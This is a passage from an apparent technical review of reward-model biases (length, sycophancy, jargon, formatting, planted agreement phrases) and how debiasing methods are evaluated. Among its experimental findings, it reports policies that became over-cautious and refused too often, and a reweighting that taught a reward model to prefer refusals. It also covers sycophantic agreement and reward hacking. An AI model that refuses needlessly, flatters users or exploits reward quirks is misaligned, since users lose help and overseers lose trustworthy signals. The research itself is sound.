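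Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. Before the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed a wrong suggestion on 52 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer, averaged over four datasets. The correction lowered this rate only to 50 percent, but it lowered the rate at which the model accepted a right suggestion on questions it would otherwise get wrong from 82 percent to 28 percent. Skywork-Qwen-8B followed fewer wrong suggestions after the correction (18 percent, down from 26) but also accepted fewer right ones (26 percent, down from 44). A user's suggestion sometimes helps a reward model find the right answer, but a planted agreement phrase never does, so the phrase is a poor stand-in for this bias.

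The researchers also measured how much rewards depend on the style of particular language models, a bias that few experimenters would think to plant. They compared a response's probability under one language model with its probability under nine others, and correlated the difference with the reward. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

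Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, measured to check for damage, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with the length correction. The statistical test treated a loss of less than 5 points as acceptable. That margin is as wide as the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a correction could pass the test and still cause a loss that developers would care about.

### Training on pairs written against a bias

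Developers can also train a reward model on extra pairs meant to counter a bias. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset, *OffsetBias*, to target biases like a preference for concrete details or familiar facts. A reward model debiased with it still favoured bold type, and its win rate for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent. The better responses in the new pairs may have contained more lists, or the model may have relied more on lists once other clues became less useful. A test limited to the targeted biases would have missed the increase.

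*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests a similar treatment on five natural biases and compares the results with people's preferences. The researchers took pairs from the Skywork dataset in which neither response had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They then fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per bias. For the evaluation, GPT-4o rewrote answers to add a feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions compared were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per bias, and their majority vote was the standard.

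Before treatment, the models preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 percent. Treating length, jargon and vagueness jointly lowered the models' rate to 45.2 percent, closing a little over half of the gap. The table shows the effect of treating each bias separately, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Disagreement is the share of pairs in which a model and the majority of people prefer different versions.

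| Bias | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

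For length, the models' average preference moved well towards people's, but their choices on individual pairs hardly did. Some reduction in disagreement would follow from the lower average alone. If a model prefers the longer version in a share s of pairs, people do so in a share h, and the two are unrelated, then

disagreement = s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)

With h = 0.337, lowering s from 0.601 to 0.452 would reduce disagreement by 4.9 points, from 53 to 48 percent. The joint treatment reduced it by 3.6 points, so there is no sign that the models became better at recognising when people want a longer answer.

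The human votes may be too noisy to show such an improvement. For length, the published agreement rate is 71.9 percent, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so all three people must have agreed in only about 16 percent of the pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree 25 percent of the time, or less often if they could also call a tie, as these people could. The average across pairs is more informative, since people preferred the longer version in only about 30 of the 89 pairs with a majority. For vagueness, where the researchers themselves voted, the same calculation gives unanimous votes in 57 percent of pairs. Disagreement also fell most for vagueness.

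This kind of training risks penalizing features that a model does not overvalue, as the results for list structure and sycophancy show. Before the treatment, the models preferred structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. The treatment still lowered both rates, and disagreement with people may have risen slightly. The training adds the feature only to rejected responses, so the size of the penalty depends on how long training lasts, not on how much people dislike the feature. The bonus for a phrase planted only in chosen responses depends on training length in the same way.

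The results for jargon also show how a natural bias differs from a planted one. In a sample of the Skywork training data, when only one response had jargon, labellers picked it 54.4 percent of the time. But when the rewriting changed little besides the jargon, people preferred the version with it in only 20.9 percent of pairs. In ordinary data, jargon probably often comes with real expertise, so labellers reward the two together, whereas a phrase inserted at random has no such link to expertise.

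### Finding a bias before removing it

All the treatments so far start from a bias that someone has already named. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find biases by explaining why a reward model prefers one response to another. The explainer proposes specific behaviours, such as restating the user's details. A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation counts as correct if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal, and the explainer learns to favour such explanations.

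For RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model He and colleagues studied most closely, 43 to 45 percent of the trained explainer's proposals passed both checks, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. If every edit moved the reward up or down at random, about a quarter would pass. The researchers then sampled 50 response pairs, filtered the explanations with the same checks and arrived at six suspected biases, including padding, polished language, added uses that nobody asked for, and precise statements of uncertainty.

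The edits show that a behaviour changes the reward, but not that the reward model is wrong to reward it. He et al. left that judgement largely to a language model, GPT-5.5, which combined and filtered the candidates. Such judgements are debatable. For example, their item on uncertainty treats figures such as "80–90% confidence" as a way to seem credible, whereas *One Bias After Another* tried to stop reward models from penalising expressions of doubt. The two positions are compatible if the figures are invented, but a reward model trained against the figures might learn to penalise honest doubt as well.

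To remove the six biases, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add them to rejected responses, then continued training three reward models on the new pairs. They also trained each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, a control that many debiasing studies lack. The table gives accuracy in percent on two benchmarks of known biases and reward hacks.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
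|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the gain. Without that control, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of debiasing. The targeted pairs clearly produced further gains for the two weaker models, especially on JudgeBiasBench, but made almost no difference for the Skywork model.

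He and colleagues also cite *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), in which language models repeatedly propose and test biases. That paper focuses on finding biases rather than removing them. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of their own search to RewardBench 2 and found patterns that predict the labels, but they did not test whether any reward model relies on those patterns. This matters because in their work on classifiers, the search found patterns in sentiment data that predicted the labels but that the model did not use, and debiasing against them did not help.

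### Reweighting the training pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) use a benchmark, RM-Bench, to describe the unwanted behaviour without naming a feature. Each RM-Bench question has right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in an easy comparison, the wrong answer has it in a hard one, and the styles match in a normal one. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on easy and hard comparisons.

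The method estimates how each training pair affects these accuracies. After training a reward model in the usual way, the researchers sample many slightly different sets of weights around the trained ones. For each set they record the loss on every training pair and on each part of the benchmark. They then compute

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. From these values they calculate a weight for each of 74,508 Skywork pairs, meant to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. They swap the labels of the 5.3 percent of pairs with negative weights, then train a new reward model on the reweighted data. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

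| Part of RM-Bench | Easy, before | Hard, before | Easy, after | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 29.9 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 | 29.1 | 73.2 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 74.9 | 52.2 | 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 42.4 | 73.6 | 56.6 |

Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points overall, but the effects varied widely by domain. The difference between easy and hard comparisons disappeared in chat, while nothing changed in code. On safety questions that a model should answer, the bias reversed, and the reward model did much worse when the right answer was the more elaborate one.

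Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so the researchers could look for the pairs that caused the reversal. They found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had swapped the labels of 27 percent of these pairs and cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. These changes were meant to reduce the preference for length, but they also taught the model to prefer refusals. When the researchers reset these weights to 1, the loss on easy comparisons in this category shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on hard comparisons remained.

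The researchers also tried setting separate targets for each category. This avoided the reversal and raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with a 1.4-point drop for the simpler target. The finer targets appear to have fit RM-Bench at the expense of RewardBench 2. Neither benchmark was a fresh test, because RM-Bench was also used to define the targets and the researchers acknowledge that they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

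The weights also give evidence about where natural biases come from. The researchers calculated them on Gemma 2 9B, but reward models built on the 2B and 27B versions gained 16.0 and 13.6 points on hard comparisons when trained with the same weights. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 2.8 points, even though it started with a similar gap between easy and hard comparisons. If the bias came entirely from the labels, the reweighted data should have helped all four models about equally, so some of the bias probably depends on how each language model learns from those labels.

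### When two measures of length bias disagree

A reward model should give no bonus for a planted phrase, but for a natural feature, researchers have to choose a standard of success. Different standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

In *One Bias After Another*, for example, AllenAI-Llama-8B heavily penalised verbose answers to mathematics questions, and the correction removed most of the penalty. On RewardBench 2, however, its rewards already rose with length before the correction, with a rank correlation of 0.369, and the correction increased this to 0.441. The correction therefore made a length bias worse if the target is zero correlation, but nearly removed a bias against verbose answers if the target is equal accuracy on concise and verbose answers.

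The researchers prefer the second standard because it holds correctness fixed. Longer responses in a general benchmark may be better, or they may answer prompts whose responses a model scores highly for other reasons, so a correlation across all responses does not isolate the effect of length. Differences between prompts also affect Yang and colleagues' length measure for CausalRM, and would affect any correlation computed across a whole dataset.

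Comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences between prompts, though longer responses may still be better. The researchers compared 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across the five models, the correction lowered the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. They built this correction from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because they had found that the source of the examples matters for open-ended questions. On held-out mathematics questions, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the highest-reward answer out of 64 was correct 62.8 percent of the time, up from 62.1 percent.

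## What no score on a fixed test set can certify

Almost every test so far, including the accuracy gap, uses fixed responses that the trained policy did not write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such responses can show that a debiasing method worked, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Their argument depends on a precise account of what removing a bias means and what can happen afterwards.

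### Reliance, mitigation and outcomes

The theory starts with a list of measurable features φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user, and a fixed test set μ of prompts and responses. A reward model's reliance on the features is the set of coefficients from a linear regression of its scores r on them:

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ · E[φ r]

Here φ is the column of all K features and both averages run over μ. The coefficient g_i is the change in score per unit of feature i when the other features stay the same.

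A mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The standard example subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

r′ = r − g_i · φ_i

On the test set, this makes the coefficient of feature i exactly zero and leaves the others unchanged. A length penalty has the same form, with a hand-picked constant instead of g_i.

The outcome depends on two policies. Let π be the best KL-penalised policy for the original reward r and π′ the best one for r′, with the same starting model and the same β. Lamparth and colleagues compare them by

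ΔJ = average true reward under π′ − average true reward under π

Δ_j = average of φ_j under π′ − average of φ_j under π

and sort the outcomes by ΔJ and by the drift Δ_j in every irrelevant feature other than the target:

| True reward | No other irrelevant feature changes | At least one other irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (ΔJ > 0) | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same (ΔJ = 0) | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
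| Falls (ΔJ < 0) | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Earlier definitions of reward hacking, such as the one in *Correlated Proxies*, describe what happens when a policy optimises one given reward. They do not include the edit that turns r into r′, so they cannot distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved.

### Two correlated features

Suppose the first feature is length and the second is expressed confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Hedging makes answers longer, so let the two have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting model's responses. Assume that these responses follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights c. The optimal policy is proportional to

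exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + cᵀφ/β)

and completing the square shows that it is also Gaussian, with the same covariance and a mean of Σc/β.

With weights (1, 1) and β = 1, each bonus raises its own feature's average by 1 and, through the correlation, lowers the other's by 0.5. Average length and average confidence therefore each rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Now a mitigation sets the weight on length to zero. The new means are −0.5 for length and 1 for confidence. The policy's answers are shorter than the starting model's, although the reward no longer depends on length, and the drift in confidence has doubled. The bonus for confidence has not changed, but the mitigation removed the length bonus that had been holding confidence down.

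The reward's overall size does not explain this either, because the standard deviation of the reward over the starting model's responses is 1 both before and after the mitigation.

If the target is instead zero correlation between reward and length, as it is for methods such as ODIN, a length weight of 0.5 achieves it in this example.

| Weights on length and confidence | Correlation of reward with length | Average length | Average confidence |
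|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Zero correlation keeps average length at the starting model's level, but confidence still rises by half. Lamparth and colleagues saw length and confidence move in these directions when they trained a real policy with a length penalty.

### One test result, four outcomes

The first theorem says that for any β > 0 there is a single choice of test set μ, rewards r and r′, true reward R and features φ, together with four starting models, such that

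B(r, r′, R, φ; μ) is the same in all four cases for every score B

while the four outcomes are success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. B can be any quantity computed from the rewards, the true reward and the features on the test set. It includes accuracy, win rates, correlations with length, regression coefficients and any combination of them. Lamparth and colleagues place the headline accuracies of RewardBench and RM-Bench in this class.

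The proof adds a third feature, quality, which is the true reward. The reward model gives all three features a weight of 1, and the mitigation sets the first weight to zero. In the test set the three features are independent. Only the starting model varies between the four cases, through the correlations between the first feature and the other two in its responses. The formula for the optimal mean then gives

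Δ₂ = −(correlation of features 1 and 2)/β

ΔJ = −(correlation of feature 1 and quality)/β

so the two correlations determine the outcome. The table uses β = 1.

| Outcome | Correlation of features 1 and 2 | Correlation of feature 1 and quality | Average of feature 2, before and after | True reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
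| Bias substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 |

No score on the fixed test set depends on the starting model, so the scores are the same in every row. It was harder to show that the outcomes can differ.

In Lamparth and colleagues' version, the correlation between the first two features in the middle rows is +0.5. The second feature then falls from 1.5 to 1. They still call this substitution because their definition counts a change in either direction, although a fall in a second bias would normally be an improvement. The table reverses the sign of the correlation, which gives a real shift towards the second feature. The proof still holds, because the covariance matrix is valid whenever the squares of the two correlations add up to less than 1.

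In all four rows, the mitigated policy ends with the same averages for feature 2 and quality. The rows differ only in what the original bias did. In the last row, the starting model's responses with more of feature 1 also tended to be better, so the bias had been raising true reward by accident. A tester who sampled only the mitigated policy and compared these averages could not tell the rows apart either.

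### Why knowing the truth about a planted bias does not help

When the bias is planted and the answers are checkable, the experimenter knows both the irrelevant feature and the true reward. The theorem still applies, because B takes φ and R as inputs. The experimenter still doesn't know how the planted feature correlates with everything else in the responses of the policy that a developer will later train.

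A reward model might give every response to a question the same score, except for a bonus of 2.77 when the response includes "Yes, you are right." If the starting model uses the phrase in 20 percent of its answers, the bonus raises that share to 80 percent at β = 1. A perfect debiasing method brings it back to 20 percent.

Suppose the user has suggested the right answer, and the starting model is correct in 90 percent of responses with the phrase and 60 percent of those without it. Training on the biased reward produces a policy that is correct 84 percent of the time, and debiasing lowers this to 66 percent. Now suppose the user has suggested a wrong answer, and the starting model is correct in 10 percent of responses with the phrase and 40 percent of those without it. Debiasing then raises accuracy from 16 to 34 percent. The reward model, the debiasing method and the size of the accuracy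 gap between responses with and without the phrase are the same in both cases.

The theorem covers fixed test sets of any richness, so it also applies to the harder planted test proposed earlier, which adds new paraphrases, noisy labels and a second planted feature. That test can still show that a method failed to remove the bonus, but it cannot show that removing the bonus did any good.

If the starting model uses a phrase at random, independently of everything else, and the reward is a bonus for the phrase plus a term that ignores it, then removing the bonus changes only how often the phrase appears. True reward and the other features stay the same, so the result counts as "no effect" in the taxonomy, even though the method could have cut the phrase from 72 percent of responses to 1 percent. With best-of-n, removing the bonus raises true reward even when the phrase is independent of quality,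 because a response with the phrase can otherwise be selected over a better one.

### Adding the policies' own responses

The second theorem states that if the tester also has responses from π and π′, knows their true rewards, and knows which features are irrelevant, then the sign of ΔJ and the values of Δ_j correctly identify the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these quantities. The theorem is useful because it lists what to measure, and the list includes neither the reward model's scores nor the fixed test set.

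A fixed set is enough in only one case, when the test responses come from the starting model and β is known. The tester can then weight each response by exp(r/β), normalised for each prompt, and use the weighted averages to estimate what π would do. Weighting by exp(r′/β) does the same for π′. Lamparth and colleagues regard this as policy evaluation on stored samples, and warn that it becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses the starting model rarely writes.

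In the Gaussian example, that happens quickly as β falls. When the reward has a standard deviation of 1, weighting multiplies the effective sample size by exp(−1/β²). For ten thousand stored responses, the effective sample size is about 3,700 at β = 1, about 180 at β = 0.5 and less than one at β = 0.25.

The mitigation's coefficient g_i is estimated from the test set, so the choice of test set can also affect the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a reward whose squared term makes its slope change along the first feature. On a test set centred at the starting model's average, the estimated coefficient is 1.0, and subtracting it leads to harmful substitution (ΔJ = −0.10). On a test set centred 1.5 standard deviations lower, the coefficient is −1.4, so the same procedure adds a bonus for the feature and leads to a contaminated success (ΔJ = +0.14). Zhao and colleagues found a curved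 relation between length and reward in a real reward model, so two developers who estimate a linear length correction, one on short answers and the other on long ones, may well get different corrections.

### Thirty published mitigations

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reports the evidence that the second theorem requires.

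In five of the works, true reward falls in at least one setting. Lamparth and colleagues found this in their own best-of-n experiments for two of them, the calibration of Huang and colleagues and the direction removal in *One Bias After Another*. Three of the Lamparth group also co-wrote *One Bias After Another*. In two other works, *A Long Way to Go* and a paper by Bu and colleagues, the method is balancing the training data by length, which Bu and colleagues use as a baseline. The fifth, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* by Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), adds a length penalty to DPO. At one KL setting, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56 to about 45 percent. Park, Rafailov and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each figure comes from one training run, so the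 disagreement is hard to settle.

Another twelve works report that the mitigated policy did better, but do not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. They include the product of experts, ODIN, ALBM, ensembles, the MMD penalty, FiMi-RM and the data augmentation in *RRM*. Several report the length of the policy's responses, but length was usually the bias they were trying to remove. None of the 30 works measures how much confidence the responses express, although hedging is one of the first things a length penalty is likely to remove.

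The remaining thirteen, including DIR, CARD and the reweighting method in *Patterning in Practice*, do not isolate the effect of the mitigation on a policy's true reward. CausalRM and InfoRM are not in the survey.

The planted-phrase results are weaker than this grouping suggests. The MMD penalty is in the middle group because policies trained with its unconditional version classified the sentiment of restaurant and film reviews more accurately. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not measure true reward in their planted-phrase experiment. The conditional version, which did best in that experiment, lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, though Lamparth and colleagues say a failed training run may be the cause.

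The count of zero out of 30 measures how researchers report their results. A method in the middle group may have worked perfectly, and the missing measurements would then confirm it. The standard is new, so most of these researchers could not have known about it.

### What to report

Lamparth and colleagues propose four rules for anyone who claims to have removed a bias.

1. Run best-of-n, or a short PPO or GRPO training, with the reward before and after the mitigation, and report the change in true reward.
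2. Report the change in other irrelevant features of the policy's responses, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the standard deviation of the reward scores before and after.
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, and estimate reliance from differences between responses to the same prompt.

The third rule exists because accuracy ignores the size of score differences. In the Gaussian example, halving all the mitigated scores would leave every ranking the same but have the same effect as doubling β, and average confidence would fall from 1 back to 0.5, its value before the mitigation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result about training speed in a separate theorem. For any starting policy, some reward model ranks all responses correctly but separates their scores so little that the policy improves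 extremely slowly, and a less accurate reward model can then do better.

If true reward falls, Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction, r − s · g_i · φ_i for s between 0 and 1. An improvement at an intermediate strength means the correction was in the right direction but too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried useful information. The true reward should come from a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria, because otherwise the judge may reward the same mistakes.

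Following the rules takes a manageable amount of compute for best-of-n but a lot for training. With two starting models, two rewards and three random seeds, each mitigation requires 12 policy runs. Lamparth and colleagues' own training experiment also has 12 runs, but all use one starting model, so it does not meet their fourth rule.

### How far the argument reaches

The first theorem proves that four starting models can have identical test results but different outcomes. It does not establish how often a real mitigation fails, and Lamparth and colleagues state that their Gaussian constructions are not models of actual training. Judging how common the problem is requires measurements.

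Scores on fixed test sets do partly predict policy quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with increasing amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policies under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, which is high enough to be useful to developers choosing among reward models. But these models differed in random noise, and the correlation might be lower among models that differ in which bias was removed.

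The exact definition of success is also nearly impossible to meet, because it requires exactly zero drift in every other irrelevant feature. In the Gaussian setting, even a correlation of 0.01 between two features rules that out. For real data, Lamparth and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, by default the width of the statistical error. This default lets a small study report "no redirection" more easily than a large one. With 20 responses from each policy, the tolerance for a feature measured in standard deviations is about 0.6, so the drift of 0.5 in the example would usually count as no drift. With 20,000 responses, the tolerance is 0.02, so a shift too small for any user to notice would count as redirection.

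Tracking more features adds false alarms. If no feature really changes, testing three independent features at the 95 percent level still produces at least one apparent drift 14 percent of the time, and testing twenty does so 64 percent of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept this to miss fewer cases of real drift. They also mention tolerances set as a share of the original value. Fixing such a tolerance in advance, and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie inside it, would work for both small and large studies.

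Even perfect measurements can miss a substitution, because a policy can drift towards a feature that nobody tracked. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". Averages can also hide changes. If a policy becomes overconfident on half the questions and too hesitant on the other half, its average confidence may stay the same.

The taxonomy also leaves out drift towards any feature that is partly informative, as length usually is. A method that removed sycophancy but made the policy pad its answers could therefore count as a clean success if true reward rose overall. Lamparth and colleagues call this conservative because it undercounts substitutions. But undercounting is the less cautious error for a developer who wants to know whether a mitigation is safe to use.

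## Training policies against debiased reward models

Zhang and colleagues optimised policies against the reward models they had trained on planted bold type and lists. In their first experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and they trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. They did this with three reward models that had a planted preference for bold type, lists or both, and with a baseline reward model trained after deleting all formatted pairs. All four policies used more bold type and more lists than the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and planting a preference for a feature strengthened the effect.

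Zhang and colleagues take the baseline's result as further evidence that deleting formatted data is not enough. But the baseline had shown almost no preference for lists in matched pairs, so lists may have spread because the responses containing them were also longer or better. A feature can become more common in a policy's responses even if the reward model gives it no bonus.

Best-of-n selection had a similar but modest effect. As n grew, the reward model with both planted biases raised the share of selected responses with bold type from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. The effect was weaker than the same model's win rates of 80 percent or more on matched pairs had suggested, but the responses here also differed in content.

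### Repeated training and planted formatting

The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-SFT, which hardly ever used bold type, with the reward model that had both planted biases. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the responses before training begins. For iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues split the 60,000 prompts into three rounds, and the newest policy wrote the responses for each round. PPO also trains on the current policy's responses.

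The table shows the percentage of responses with each feature and two measures of quality. AlpacaEval 2 is a length-corrected win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. GSM8K is a set of school math problems with checkable answers.

| Policy | Bold type | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
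| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Iterative DPO amplified both features more than offline DPO did with the same number of prompts. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, the policy was already about as biased as the offline one. Iterative DPO may have amplified the features more because Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the newest policy after each round, so the KL penalty only limited how far the policy could move within a round. If every round reached the KL-penalised optimum, three rounds would have the same effect as one round with β a third as large, and the odds of bold type would rise by the same factor each time. Offline DPO multiplied those odds by about 12, and iterative DPO multiplied them by about 99, slightly less than two twelvefold increases in succession.

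PPO produced far more bold type than offline DPO but only slightly more lists. PPO's KL coefficient started at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, so the weaker penalty could explain part of the difference.

However, the planted bias may not be the main cause of the bold type. Zhang and colleagues also list an earlier policy trained by iterative DPO from the same starting model. Its reward model was trained on a larger dataset with no planted pairs, yet the policy used bold type in 41.5 percent of its responses, more than any policy in the table. The table doesn't include a policy trained on the filtered baseline, which would have shown how much the planted pairs added.

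There is also little sign that true reward fell. GSM8K accuracy rose with both kinds of DPO. It fell by 3.3 points with PPO, but an earlier PPO policy without planted pairs scored about the same (74.1). The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are weaker evidence because GPT-4 models themselves tend to favour formatting.

Zhang and colleagues used their debiased two-head reward model only to rank existing language models, not to train a policy. The Llama models ranked one to three places lower than they did under an ordinary reward model, while the Claude and GPT-4 models ranked higher.

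### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with a correction for a natural bias, and measured several features besides the one they were correcting. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on the reward

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

where r is the score from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and ran four random seeds for each value. To measure true reward, they asked the policies 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, served as a check on general ability. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

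| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution, with confidence replacing length as the penalty removes hedging.

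Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for 0.04. The rise in confidence is statistically significant, but a reader who considered it too small to matter would call the same result overcorrection. The fall in accuracy also has a wide interval because it varied a lot between seeds.

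The strength of the penalty matters too. At λ = 4, responses were about as long as before training, and the four-point fall in accuracy could be chance. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, where responses were 22 tokens shorter than at the start. Lamparth and colleagues cut off every response at 256 tokens during training, so the unpenalised policy had little room to become wordier. The experiment is therefore better evidence about shortening responses below their original length than about removing a length bias acquired in training.

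The mechanism is still a hypothesis, because Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored the policy's confident responses higher than its other responses, and they did not count refusals on TriviaQA. They cite PPO experiments with a similar penalty on three other language models. In those experiments, quality still declined late in training, and the policies became over-cautious and refused too often. Over-caution is nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so the side effects of a length penalty may depend on the reward model and the policy.

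Sycophancy could also have increased. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who described a personal conflict, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. In the GRPO runs, the policies did not become significantly more likely to give up a right answer when the user objected, but this test may have missed any increase in endorsement, which is a different behaviour.

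### How a correction can pass overall and fail within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues also tested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues, which estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one that each of five reward models scored highest, before and after calibration. Across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, this average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation ended up negative for four of the five models, including one for which it was already negative.

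Both results can hold because the overall correlation mixes two relations. If every prompt has the same number of responses, then

overall covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' average lengths and average scores

Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1.0 and 1.1, and another has responses of 500 and 600 tokens with scores of 3.0 and 3.1. Within each prompt, 100 extra tokens add 0.1 to the score. Across all four responses, the best-fitting line rises by 0.48 per 100 tokens, mainly because the second prompt has longer responses and higher scores. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but the longer response to each prompt now scores 0.38 less than the shorter one, when before it scored 0.1 more.

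Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect which response it selects. Subtracting each prompt's average length and score before fitting the curve would keep those differences out of the correction.

The table shows the correlation within prompts before and after calibration. "Win rate" is the length-corrected share of AlpacaEval comparisons in which the response chosen after calibration beat the one chosen before. The last column gives the percentage accuracy of the chosen answers on 807 GSM8K questions.

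| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | Win rate (%) | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
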